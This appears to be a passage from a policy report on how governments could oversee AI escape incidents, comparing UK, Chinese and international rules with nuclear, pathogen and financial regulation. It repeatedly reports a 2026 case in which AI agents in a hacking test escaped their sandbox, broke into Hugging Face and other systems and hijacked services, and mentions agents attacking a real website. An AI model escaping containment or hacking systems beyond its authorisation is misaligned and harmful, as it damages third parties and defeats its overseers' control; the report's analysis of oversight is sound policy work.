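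On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he fears that Britain could lose access to models built overseas if it regulates alone. The fear is reasonable, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, but it is a much weaker argument against compulsory reporting than against compulsory testing. Few developers would leave a rich country because they had to tell its government when their agents broke into a hospital there. Britain also has territorial jurisdiction over Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London.

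The government plans to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covers essential services, data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Like the American rule on critical infrastructure, the bill would mostly produce reports from victims. Burnham concedes that it doesn't fully deal with AI.

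### What China requires

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does, but its main rules were not written for escapes. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and methods. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model if necessary, and report it. But the measures exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they probably would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

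General cybersecurity law covers part of the gap. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report significant incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure, while California allows 15 days. The Chinese rule applies once an incident causes, for example, a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal data of a million people. A developer whose agents damaged its own network that badly would have to report it, but if they damaged only someone else's network, the duty to report would more naturally fall on the victim.

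Another Chinese rule could hinder warnings to foreigners. Since 2021, China has barred people who find security flaws from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker of the flawed product. If a Chinese model escaped through a zero-day flaw in American software, the model's developer could tell the software company but might break the law by explaining the flaw to foreign victims.

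China may fill some of these gaps. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards could cover training and internal tests, which the 2023 measures leave out. But the promise gives developers no rules to follow yet, and China has put off a general AI law before.

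China's draft export controls of 16 October are more concrete. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or programming interface. This distinction is clearer than the one the US Commerce Department made in June. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

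Beijing could use these controls to learn where a restricted model is running overseas, which would help if the model escaped there. They would do little about weights already public, because the draft exempts them. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so officials could have some say before a company publishes.

### Could Washington and Beijing warn each other?

The United States and China have no obvious channel for reporting an escape. Their governments discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not produce a reporting system, and neither side appears to have announced one since. Their mutual legal assistance agreement from 2000 is for gathering evidence in criminal cases, and it would be nearly useless to an official who needed to stop an attack the same night.

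A warning would also be awkward to send. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might well see an American cyberattack and treat the claim of an accident as a cover story. The US government could support its claim with logs, but sharing them would reveal what the model could do and perhaps how its developer tests it. Agreeing in advance on whom to call and what a first notice must contain would take little effort, and neither country would have to trust the other's regulators.

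### What the international offers oblige anyone to do

Governments have made several proposals since the summer, and the most ambitious ones are the furthest from binding anybody.

| Offer | Status in early December 2026 | Present obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Governments and companies began signing on 9 November | Promises, with no penalty for breaking them |
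| Manchester Compact | Britain wants agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 | None |
| UN framework | The Secretary-General wants it within a year | None |

In one promise that bears directly on escapes, developers who signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to being able to shut down any model they are running, even one still in training or used only by their own staff, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The promise covers only operations "within their control", which sensibly leaves out published weights. For those, the signatories only acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards.

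The promise on incidents is much weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company could keep quiet about an escape without clearly breaking this promise. Governments also acknowledge that the law should make clear who is responsible when harm crosses borders, but they don't say who. Developers agree to support independent testing only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

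Six governments, ten companies and a few civil society groups signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's list a day later includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The complaint is fair, and the absence of the two countries that build most frontier models is at least as serious a weakness.

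Britain's Manchester Compact could fix that weakness, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham was already presenting Britain as an honest broker in September. The compact would ask for human control of AI, openness from developers, quick incident reports, independent checks, and protection against misuse. UK AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain has offered to help other countries. But G20 agreements depend on consensus and aren't legally binding, and the target date is 16 months after the Hugging Face incident. Burnham admits that governments may have to start sooner.

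The UN could include countries that own no frontier models but could still be victims of an incident. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Most existing laws do not cover near misses.

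Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue this. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss how to govern it, but neither can inspect AI developers the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The General Assembly can't impose such inspections, and the United States and China can each veto a binding order from the Security Council.

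Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when asked whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a kill switch for emergencies. She called the switch "a condition of the sale". Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. A small country could write such terms into its contracts without waiting for a treaty, which would give it some leverage over a developer that wants its business. But Barbados could not use those terms to shut down an agent that escaped from a test in California, because it never bought that agent.

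### Sharing confidential reports

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to keep companies' information confidential, but its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states share it with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement that protects it adequately. Arnold and Llerena say European incident reports could reach the United States this way, and argue that such a system would give allies a lot of security with little regulatory burden.

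Article 78 is more useful than the Paris Call's language because officials could rely on it without a new law. If OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had reached a server in Japan, the office could pass the details to a Japanese regulator under an existing arrangement. But the article permits sharing without requiring it, the office can share only what it knows, and somebody has to negotiate each arrangement before an emergency.

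Similarly, the Budapest Convention lets police send another member country information from their own investigations without waiting for a request. That works for a suspected crime, but Article 78 would suit accidents and near misses better because it doesn't require anyone to suspect an offence.

The wording refers to "regulatory authorities" in other countries, which may not cover UK AISI and CAISI. They are the British and American bodies most able to understand a report about an escaped model, but neither is a regulator. The Commission could perhaps interpret the phrase broadly or send the report through another agency. Britain could remove the doubt about its own institute by giving it the statutory role that Parliament's committees have been asking for.

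## What can be learned from the control of nuclear material and dangerous pathogens?

Nuclear and pathogen regulators are a good example to follow for reporting escapes and inspecting the places where they could start, but a poor one for controlling who has a dangerous AI model. They control physical materials, and stolen plutonium is missing from the plant's stock, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the developer. This difference matters much less for reporting, inspection and emergency shutdown, and no public body imposed any of these on OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident.

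### How the United States licenses nuclear material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States. Under its *License requirements*, nobody may own, possess, use or transfer special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) without the NRC's permission. The NRC therefore has authority before there is a product to sell or an accident to investigate. No American law requires a developer to get permission before training a model or testing how well it can hack.

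The NRC bases at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask staff about safety worries, according to the NRC's description. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives them "immediate unfettered access" to the site, equal to that of regular employees. To keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect, inspectors must disclose any existing relationship with plant staff and can stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

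Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, plant operators also have eight hours to tell the NRC about any condition that "could have prevented" an essential safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. During an event, they must also report any "plant behavior that is not understood". Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to report the hijacked internal service within hours of discovering it on 5 July.

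The NRC can also shut a plant down before an accident happens. On 24 March 1987, it learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later, it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The plant stayed closed for two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also announced a $1.25 million fine, then its largest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

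Under the rule reproduced on FindLaw, such an order can take effect immediately if safety requires it, and the company gets its hearing afterwards. An order within a week of OpenAI's alert on 27 June could have stopped the company's hacking tests before its agents got out, though a week would have been far too slow once the agents were inside Hugging Face.

The NRC has all five oversight powers over the plants it licenses, but licensing can be very slow. Between 1965 and 1970, the number of staff regulating reactors grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600%, according to the NRC's history. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than 18 months. A utility can wait that long for a plant that will run for decades, but competitors would probably make an AI model obsolete during an 18-month review.

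### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, as the NRC's *Our History* explains. The AEC repeatedly put promotion ahead of regulation.

In the 1950s, a committee of safety experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) raised concerns about Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Michigan. The AEC withheld their report from Congress's committee on atomic energy and from the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the agency was still reviewing the licence application.

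In the winter of 1970–71, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a small model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was only nine inches long, while a real core was 144 inches, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the result quiet and withheld it from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the AEC was under pressure to license plants faster and feared losing support for a new type of reactor it wanted to build.

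In 1974 Congress gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics had objected to having the same agency promote and regulate nuclear power. President Nixon, however, wanted a new agency that could speed up licensing during the energy crisis. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted the split, which made it much easier to pass.

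CAISI has a problem similar to the AEC's because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The administration may have good security reasons for stopping CAISI from publishing its assessments. But a tester whose superiors want to beat China also has some incentive to withhold bad results, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

Splitting an agency doesn't permanently free the regulator from pressure to promote the industry. An executive order now directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. This year the agency has cut back some inspections, though it kept two resident inspectors at each plant. In September it proposed less routine reporting and new rules for reporting non-emergency events, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*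 (2026). In November it limited the work of its expert safety committee to novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This is the same committee whose report on Fermi 1 the AEC had withheld. Some of these changes may be sensible, but they also reflect the kind of pressure that the 1974 law was supposed to remove.

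### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and research into weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras, and compare the results with the country's records using a simple equation:

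material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 547 kg, the 3 kg difference could be theft or measurement error. The IAEA worries most about amounts of 8 kg or more, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, ten times that 8 kg threshold, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

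The equation also covers only material that a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Many countries have since accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test dust and soil for traces of undeclared work.

If a country refuses an inspection, the IAEA can't force its way in. Its board can find the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear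 sites, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer verify where about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was. The IAEA is fairly good at raising an alarm, but it depends on governments to act.

An IAEA for AI would also have to start with the United States and China, which build most frontier models but have less experience of submitting to such inspections than most countries. Both are among the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so they choose which of their civilian sites to offer for IAEA inspection and don't have to open their weapons programs.

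### How the Select Agent Program controls pathogens

Dangerous pathogens resemble AI models more than nuclear material does, because they can be copied. Anyone with a few living bacteria and basic equipment can grow more. The United States controls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it calls select agents, through the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the program jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

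The Federal Select Agent Program keeps a list of about 60 agents, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register before it may hold one. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and in 2024 the government refused 18 people (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which range from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms where staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Inspectors carried out 196 inspections in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*, 2025).

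A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes any exposure of a worker and any escape past the main containment barrier, whether or not anyone becomes ill. Laws passed in 2002 also require an annual report to Congress, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). In 2019 laboratories reported 219 releases, 13 losses and no thefts, and none of the releases made anyone ill. The campaign group Judicial Watch published these figures in *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*. The group also found a chart in another of the program's reports that attributed 138 releases to staff handling agents outside a safety cabinet and four to escaped animals.

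California's working group worried that governments would not have the resources to monitor reports of AI incidents. But the pathogen rules lead to about 230 reports a year, which is manageable, even though they require reports of accidents that hurt nobody.

The program can also punish a laboratory for hiding an accident. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not report it. A campaign group found out the next year through a public records request. The CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid $1 million, a far greater loss than it would have faced for reporting the infection.

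### The 2014 anthrax exposure

In June 2014 the CDC had a serious accident in one of its own laboratories. According to its *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, a scientist in Atlanta working at the second-highest biosafety level prepared extracts from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, on 5 June. The laboratory was testing whether a machine could identify the bacteria quickly. The scientist treated the extracts with a chemical that should have killed the bacteria, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the samples to laboratories with less containment.

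On 13 June a colleague noticed anthrax growing on a plate that was still in the incubator, a sign that the treatment might not have worked. The plate was still there only because a scientist who had meant to destroy it a week earlier couldn't open the steriliser's door. By then, staff in the other laboratories had been handling the samples without the protection that live anthrax requires.

About 75 CDC workers might have been exposed to anthrax in what seemed to be the largest such incident in an American laboratory for at least a decade, according to the Salisbury Post's *CDC lab workers might have been exposed to anthrax* (2014). Nobody became ill. MLO's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident* (2014) reported the CDC's conclusion that exposure to live anthrax was "extremely unlikely" but not impossible.

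The CDC reported the anthrax incident to the Select Agent Program, but could not be credibly overseen by a program it helps run. APHIS took on the oversight instead, according to ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident*, and issued its own findings alongside the CDC's internal investigation. The CDC also had to explain itself to a congressional committee in July. By contrast, UK AISI ran the AI test that went wrong this year and also wrote the official report on it. The report was candid, but the institute had no separate agency to check it.

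The CDC stopped work at the laboratory involved and banned transfers of biological material out of its most secure laboratories, according to AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014). A working group then decided, one laboratory at a time, when transfers could resume, according to a CDC statement republished by DoveMed. The CDC also put one office in charge of laboratory safety and set up a group of outside advisers. By contrast, OpenAI could resume its hacking tests in July without asking anyone outside the company.

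A duty to report works only if employees understand it. In a separate accident the same year, a CDC laboratory shipped flu samples contaminated with the far more dangerous H5N1 virus. The CDC found that poor understanding of the reporting rules helped to delay the report. The CDC helps to run the reporting system and its own scientists didn't understand it, so engineers at an AI company will need training.

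### Research rules that depend on funding

The Select Agent Program controls who may hold a pathogen, but a laboratory can also make a harmless germ dangerous. The government has policies on dual-use research of concern, which is research that could do serious harm if misused. These policies are enforced mainly through federal grants, so they don't cover private laboratories that don't take such grants.

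In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the 2024 policy. The order also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

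*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. Research that might have such a result needs an independent review. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of funding stays in place until the new system is ready.

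Private laboratories are still mostly outside the policy. It "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The same approach would work badly for AI because frontier developers depend more on customers and investors than on research grants. Anthropic kept releasing new models after the president ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its products.

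The policy's rule for unexpected results would suit AI very well, though. Researchers whose federally funded work unexpectedly turns out to be prohibited must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. AI developers need such a rule even more than biologists do, because they often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it.

### Does AI meet the conditions that make these controls work?

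Controls on nuclear material and pathogens work best when officials can count the hazard, list it in advance, find it at a few sites, and notice a breach. AI meets some of these conditions.

| | Can officials count it? | Can they list it in advance? | Is it at few sites? | Would anyone notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | By weight | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Select agents | Stored samples, but they multiply | Known agents only | A few hundred institutions | Sometimes, after a delay |
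| Model weights | Only authorised copies | Once training is planned | Until someone publishes them | Theft leaves nothing missing |
| Capabilities | No | Partly | Wherever the model runs | Only through testing |
| Data centres | By chips and electricity | Yes | The largest ones | Hard to hide the building, easy to hide the work |
| Escapes | Only those somebody finds | No | They can end anywhere | Often not |

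The IAEA's equation can't detect the theft of model weights, because copying them doesn't reduce the closing stock. Pathogen rules are a better guide, since they restrict who has access to a pathogen and where it may be kept. A developer can also slow down theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour, copying them out would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, which gives the developer time to notice. This limit would not have helped in July, when no weights left OpenAI.

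Capabilities are the hardest to control. A regulator could list "finding unknown security flaws" as a dangerous ability, but it can't know whether a new model has that ability until someone tests it, and the result may change when a developer turns off the filters or connects new tools. Biologists have a milder form of this problem, and their 2026 policy replaced a list-based approach with a risk-based one partly because a list can't include a germ that nobody has made yet. Export officials had similar trouble defining hacking tools.

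Data centres fit the nuclear model best. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected and measured, governments can deny people access to it, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. That makes data centres a good place to look for undeclared training runs. But an inspector who counts the chips can't tell whether they are running a chatbot or a hacking test. That requires the developer's records, and it makes more sense to ask the developer for them.

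An AI escape is much harder to notice than a serious release of radiation. Detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had told anyone. Some victims of this year's AI break-ins noticed nothing. The closest equivalent to a radiation detector is a complete log of what the agents did, so a duty to report escapes would need to come with a duty to keep logs that the agents can't change.

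### The argument over nuclear and biological models for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need "something like an IAEA" that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Such a body would be considerably stronger than the real International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't restrict anything by itself.

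Other supporters want lighter controls. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, calls for developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and let independent auditors examine their test environments as well as their products. August, an AI auditor, describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records without needing to. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record, because no rule required one. A nuclear plant or an anthrax laboratory would have had to report a comparable near miss.

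August argues that none of these measures would require anyone to slow down. That may be slightly optimistic, since an audit that finds a weak sandbox ought to delay the next test. Registration "before deployment" would miss models that a company uses only internally, so it would have to start at training or the first risky test. Auditing test environments would address the problem of escape much more directly.

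In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against limiting who may have AI. They say such limits would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost is falling. They add that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure, and they would rather make society more resilient to attacks. This is a strong argument against copying the rule on plutonium. Enriching uranium still requires large, specialised plants, but an AI capability that only three companies have this year may be available to anyone next year.

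It is a much weaker argument against inspecting the companies that have the capability now. They see new dangers first, and even a few months' warning is valuable. Patching servers, the sort of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor favour, also works better when somebody has reported what the latest agents can break into.

Most of the reports that nuclear plants file concern events that hurt nobody, and they are collected to prevent the rare event that does. Some people therefore have a poor reason for rejecting the comparison when they point out that no AI escape has killed anyone, though stolen source code is nothing like a meltdown. Chernobyl exploded during a test for which the operators had turned off safety systems. OpenAI also turned off safeguards for its test, with far smaller consequences so far.

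### What would carry over

The duty to report a failed barrier within hours carries over to AI almost unchanged. The nuclear rule sensibly limits the number of reports by exempting the failure of one component if a backup in the same system was available and could do the job. An AI developer could likewise skip the report when an agent tried to get past a barrier and failed, but not when the agent got through and only luck stopped it from going further.

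The reports are more useful if one body reads them all. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, other plants had already had malfunctions similar to the one that began it, but nobody had put the information together, according to the NRC's history. The accident melted about half of a reactor's core, and afterwards the NRC set up an office to study operating data from every plant. AI developers had a comparable problem this year, when Irregular's faulty test set-up led models from several companies to attack the same real website. A body that received a report from the first company to notice could have warned the others.

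Resident inspectors would also work for AI, because there are few leading developers and much of the risky testing happens inside them. Two inspectors at each of ten companies would be only 20 people, compared with the NRC's roughly 150, though the government would have to pay enough to hire people who understand the tests. The inspectors would need the same access as employees, including to logs and network settings. Seven years is probably too long for an inspector to stay at one AI company, because the company might be able to offer them an attractive job.

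Biosafety levels could be a model for deciding how much containment a test needs. Anthropic already uses AI safety levels loosely modelled on them, but it writes its own requirements. A public body could set minimum levels instead. A routine test of a filtered model might need only a standard sandbox, while a hacking test with the filters off would need a machine with no route to the internet, vetted staff and someone monitoring the test as it runs. The same rules would apply whether or not the developer planned to sell the model.

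Even a strong sandbox would not be enough. In 1967, experts advising the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted that a melted reactor core could break through the containment building, which regulators had treated as the last line of defence. Regulators then put much more effort into preventing meltdowns. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that an agent may escape its sandbox, and to make sure that it finds no passwords to steal and that someone can switch it off quickly.

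Regulators can order a nuclear plant or pathogen laboratory to stop work before holding a hearing. The same power would also work for AI while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once someone has published the weights, shutting down a single facility would no longer stop the model, because other people could run copies elsewhere.

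## Could an industry-funded body do the regulating?

An industry-funded body could probably write containment rules faster than a federal agency and pay for better inspectors. But it would need a law requiring every frontier developer to join and a government agency with final authority over its rules and punishments, and neither exists yet. For now, six companies have promised the White House that they will check themselves. A federal task force is following up, but it cannot fine them.

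The nuclear industry's experience is a mild warning against relying on an industry-funded body alone. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects their plants and passes lessons between them. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom for years, but the plant closed only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to. The private body that most people now want to copy for AI is in finance, and it can put a company out of business.

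### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees roughly 3,200 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that it is funded by the industry and makes and enforces rules for it under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot simply leave.

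FINRA drafts rules, which the SEC publishes for comment and then approves or rejects. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules. FINRA's examiners visit firms, demand records and question staff. If they find violations, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. A firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

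Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Congress has used the same basic design for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, funded mostly by the industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He made the proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which appeared on 14 July 2026, a week before the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

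The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones that developers could not train for.

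The body's tests could help prevent escapes by looking for agents that deceive people or try to get around safeguards. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, an idea that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put near the top. But competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and Thomas thinks Congress would have to write an exception.

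The plan's main weakness, which the White House's voluntary review shares, is that it would miss a purely internal prototype like OpenAI's, because its 30 days run up to a release. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, would go further. His version would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff will use them, and its examiners would also audit training. They would need to audit the tests themselves too, because a model could escape during a hacking test required before internal use.

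Hassabis's proposal quickly drew praise from people who rarely agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the system compulsory. His condition is sensible, since Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when.

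### What happened to the Treasury plan

Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Bloomberg text in Claims Journal, says that the new regulator would report to the SEC and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal. The president had not yet looked at it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

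The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it has little ability to judge whether a model can hack a power company. It also has less legal authority than the plan implies. Congress gave it power over self-regulatory organisations for securities, and an executive order could not extend that power to require OpenAI to join one for AI.

Thomas would instead build the supervisor out of CAISI, moving its model testers out of NIST but keeping them in the Commerce Department. Because that department promotes business, this would repeat part of the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake. Thomas replies that the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the party in power. That is probably true, but being in the Commerce Department would add to the pressure on the supervisor.

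Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August progress had reportedly stopped (Hess 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, was still among the idea's supporters that month, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), but the administration does not appear to have revived the order by early December. On 29 September the president instead announced a pact under which the companies police themselves. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of how it would be enforced.

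### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the president's preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it. Unlike the rules for the voluntary review of new models, which the White House has kept private, the accord is public, and Trump posted both pages online. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

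1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

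Under the first commitment, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That wording fits the Hugging Face incident better than any federal law does, and the accord covers models in training, which the pre-release review can miss. However, the accord creates no legal duty.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

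| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these deadlines firm. They look softer in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they will start work up to a month before the companies must have any standards for them to check. Each company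 may write its own standards.

Many organisations that could cause an escape did not sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers. Irregular, the testing firm whose faulty set-up led several companies' models to attack the same real website, did not sign either. Signatories could easily improve on this by requiring their contractors to meet the same standards.

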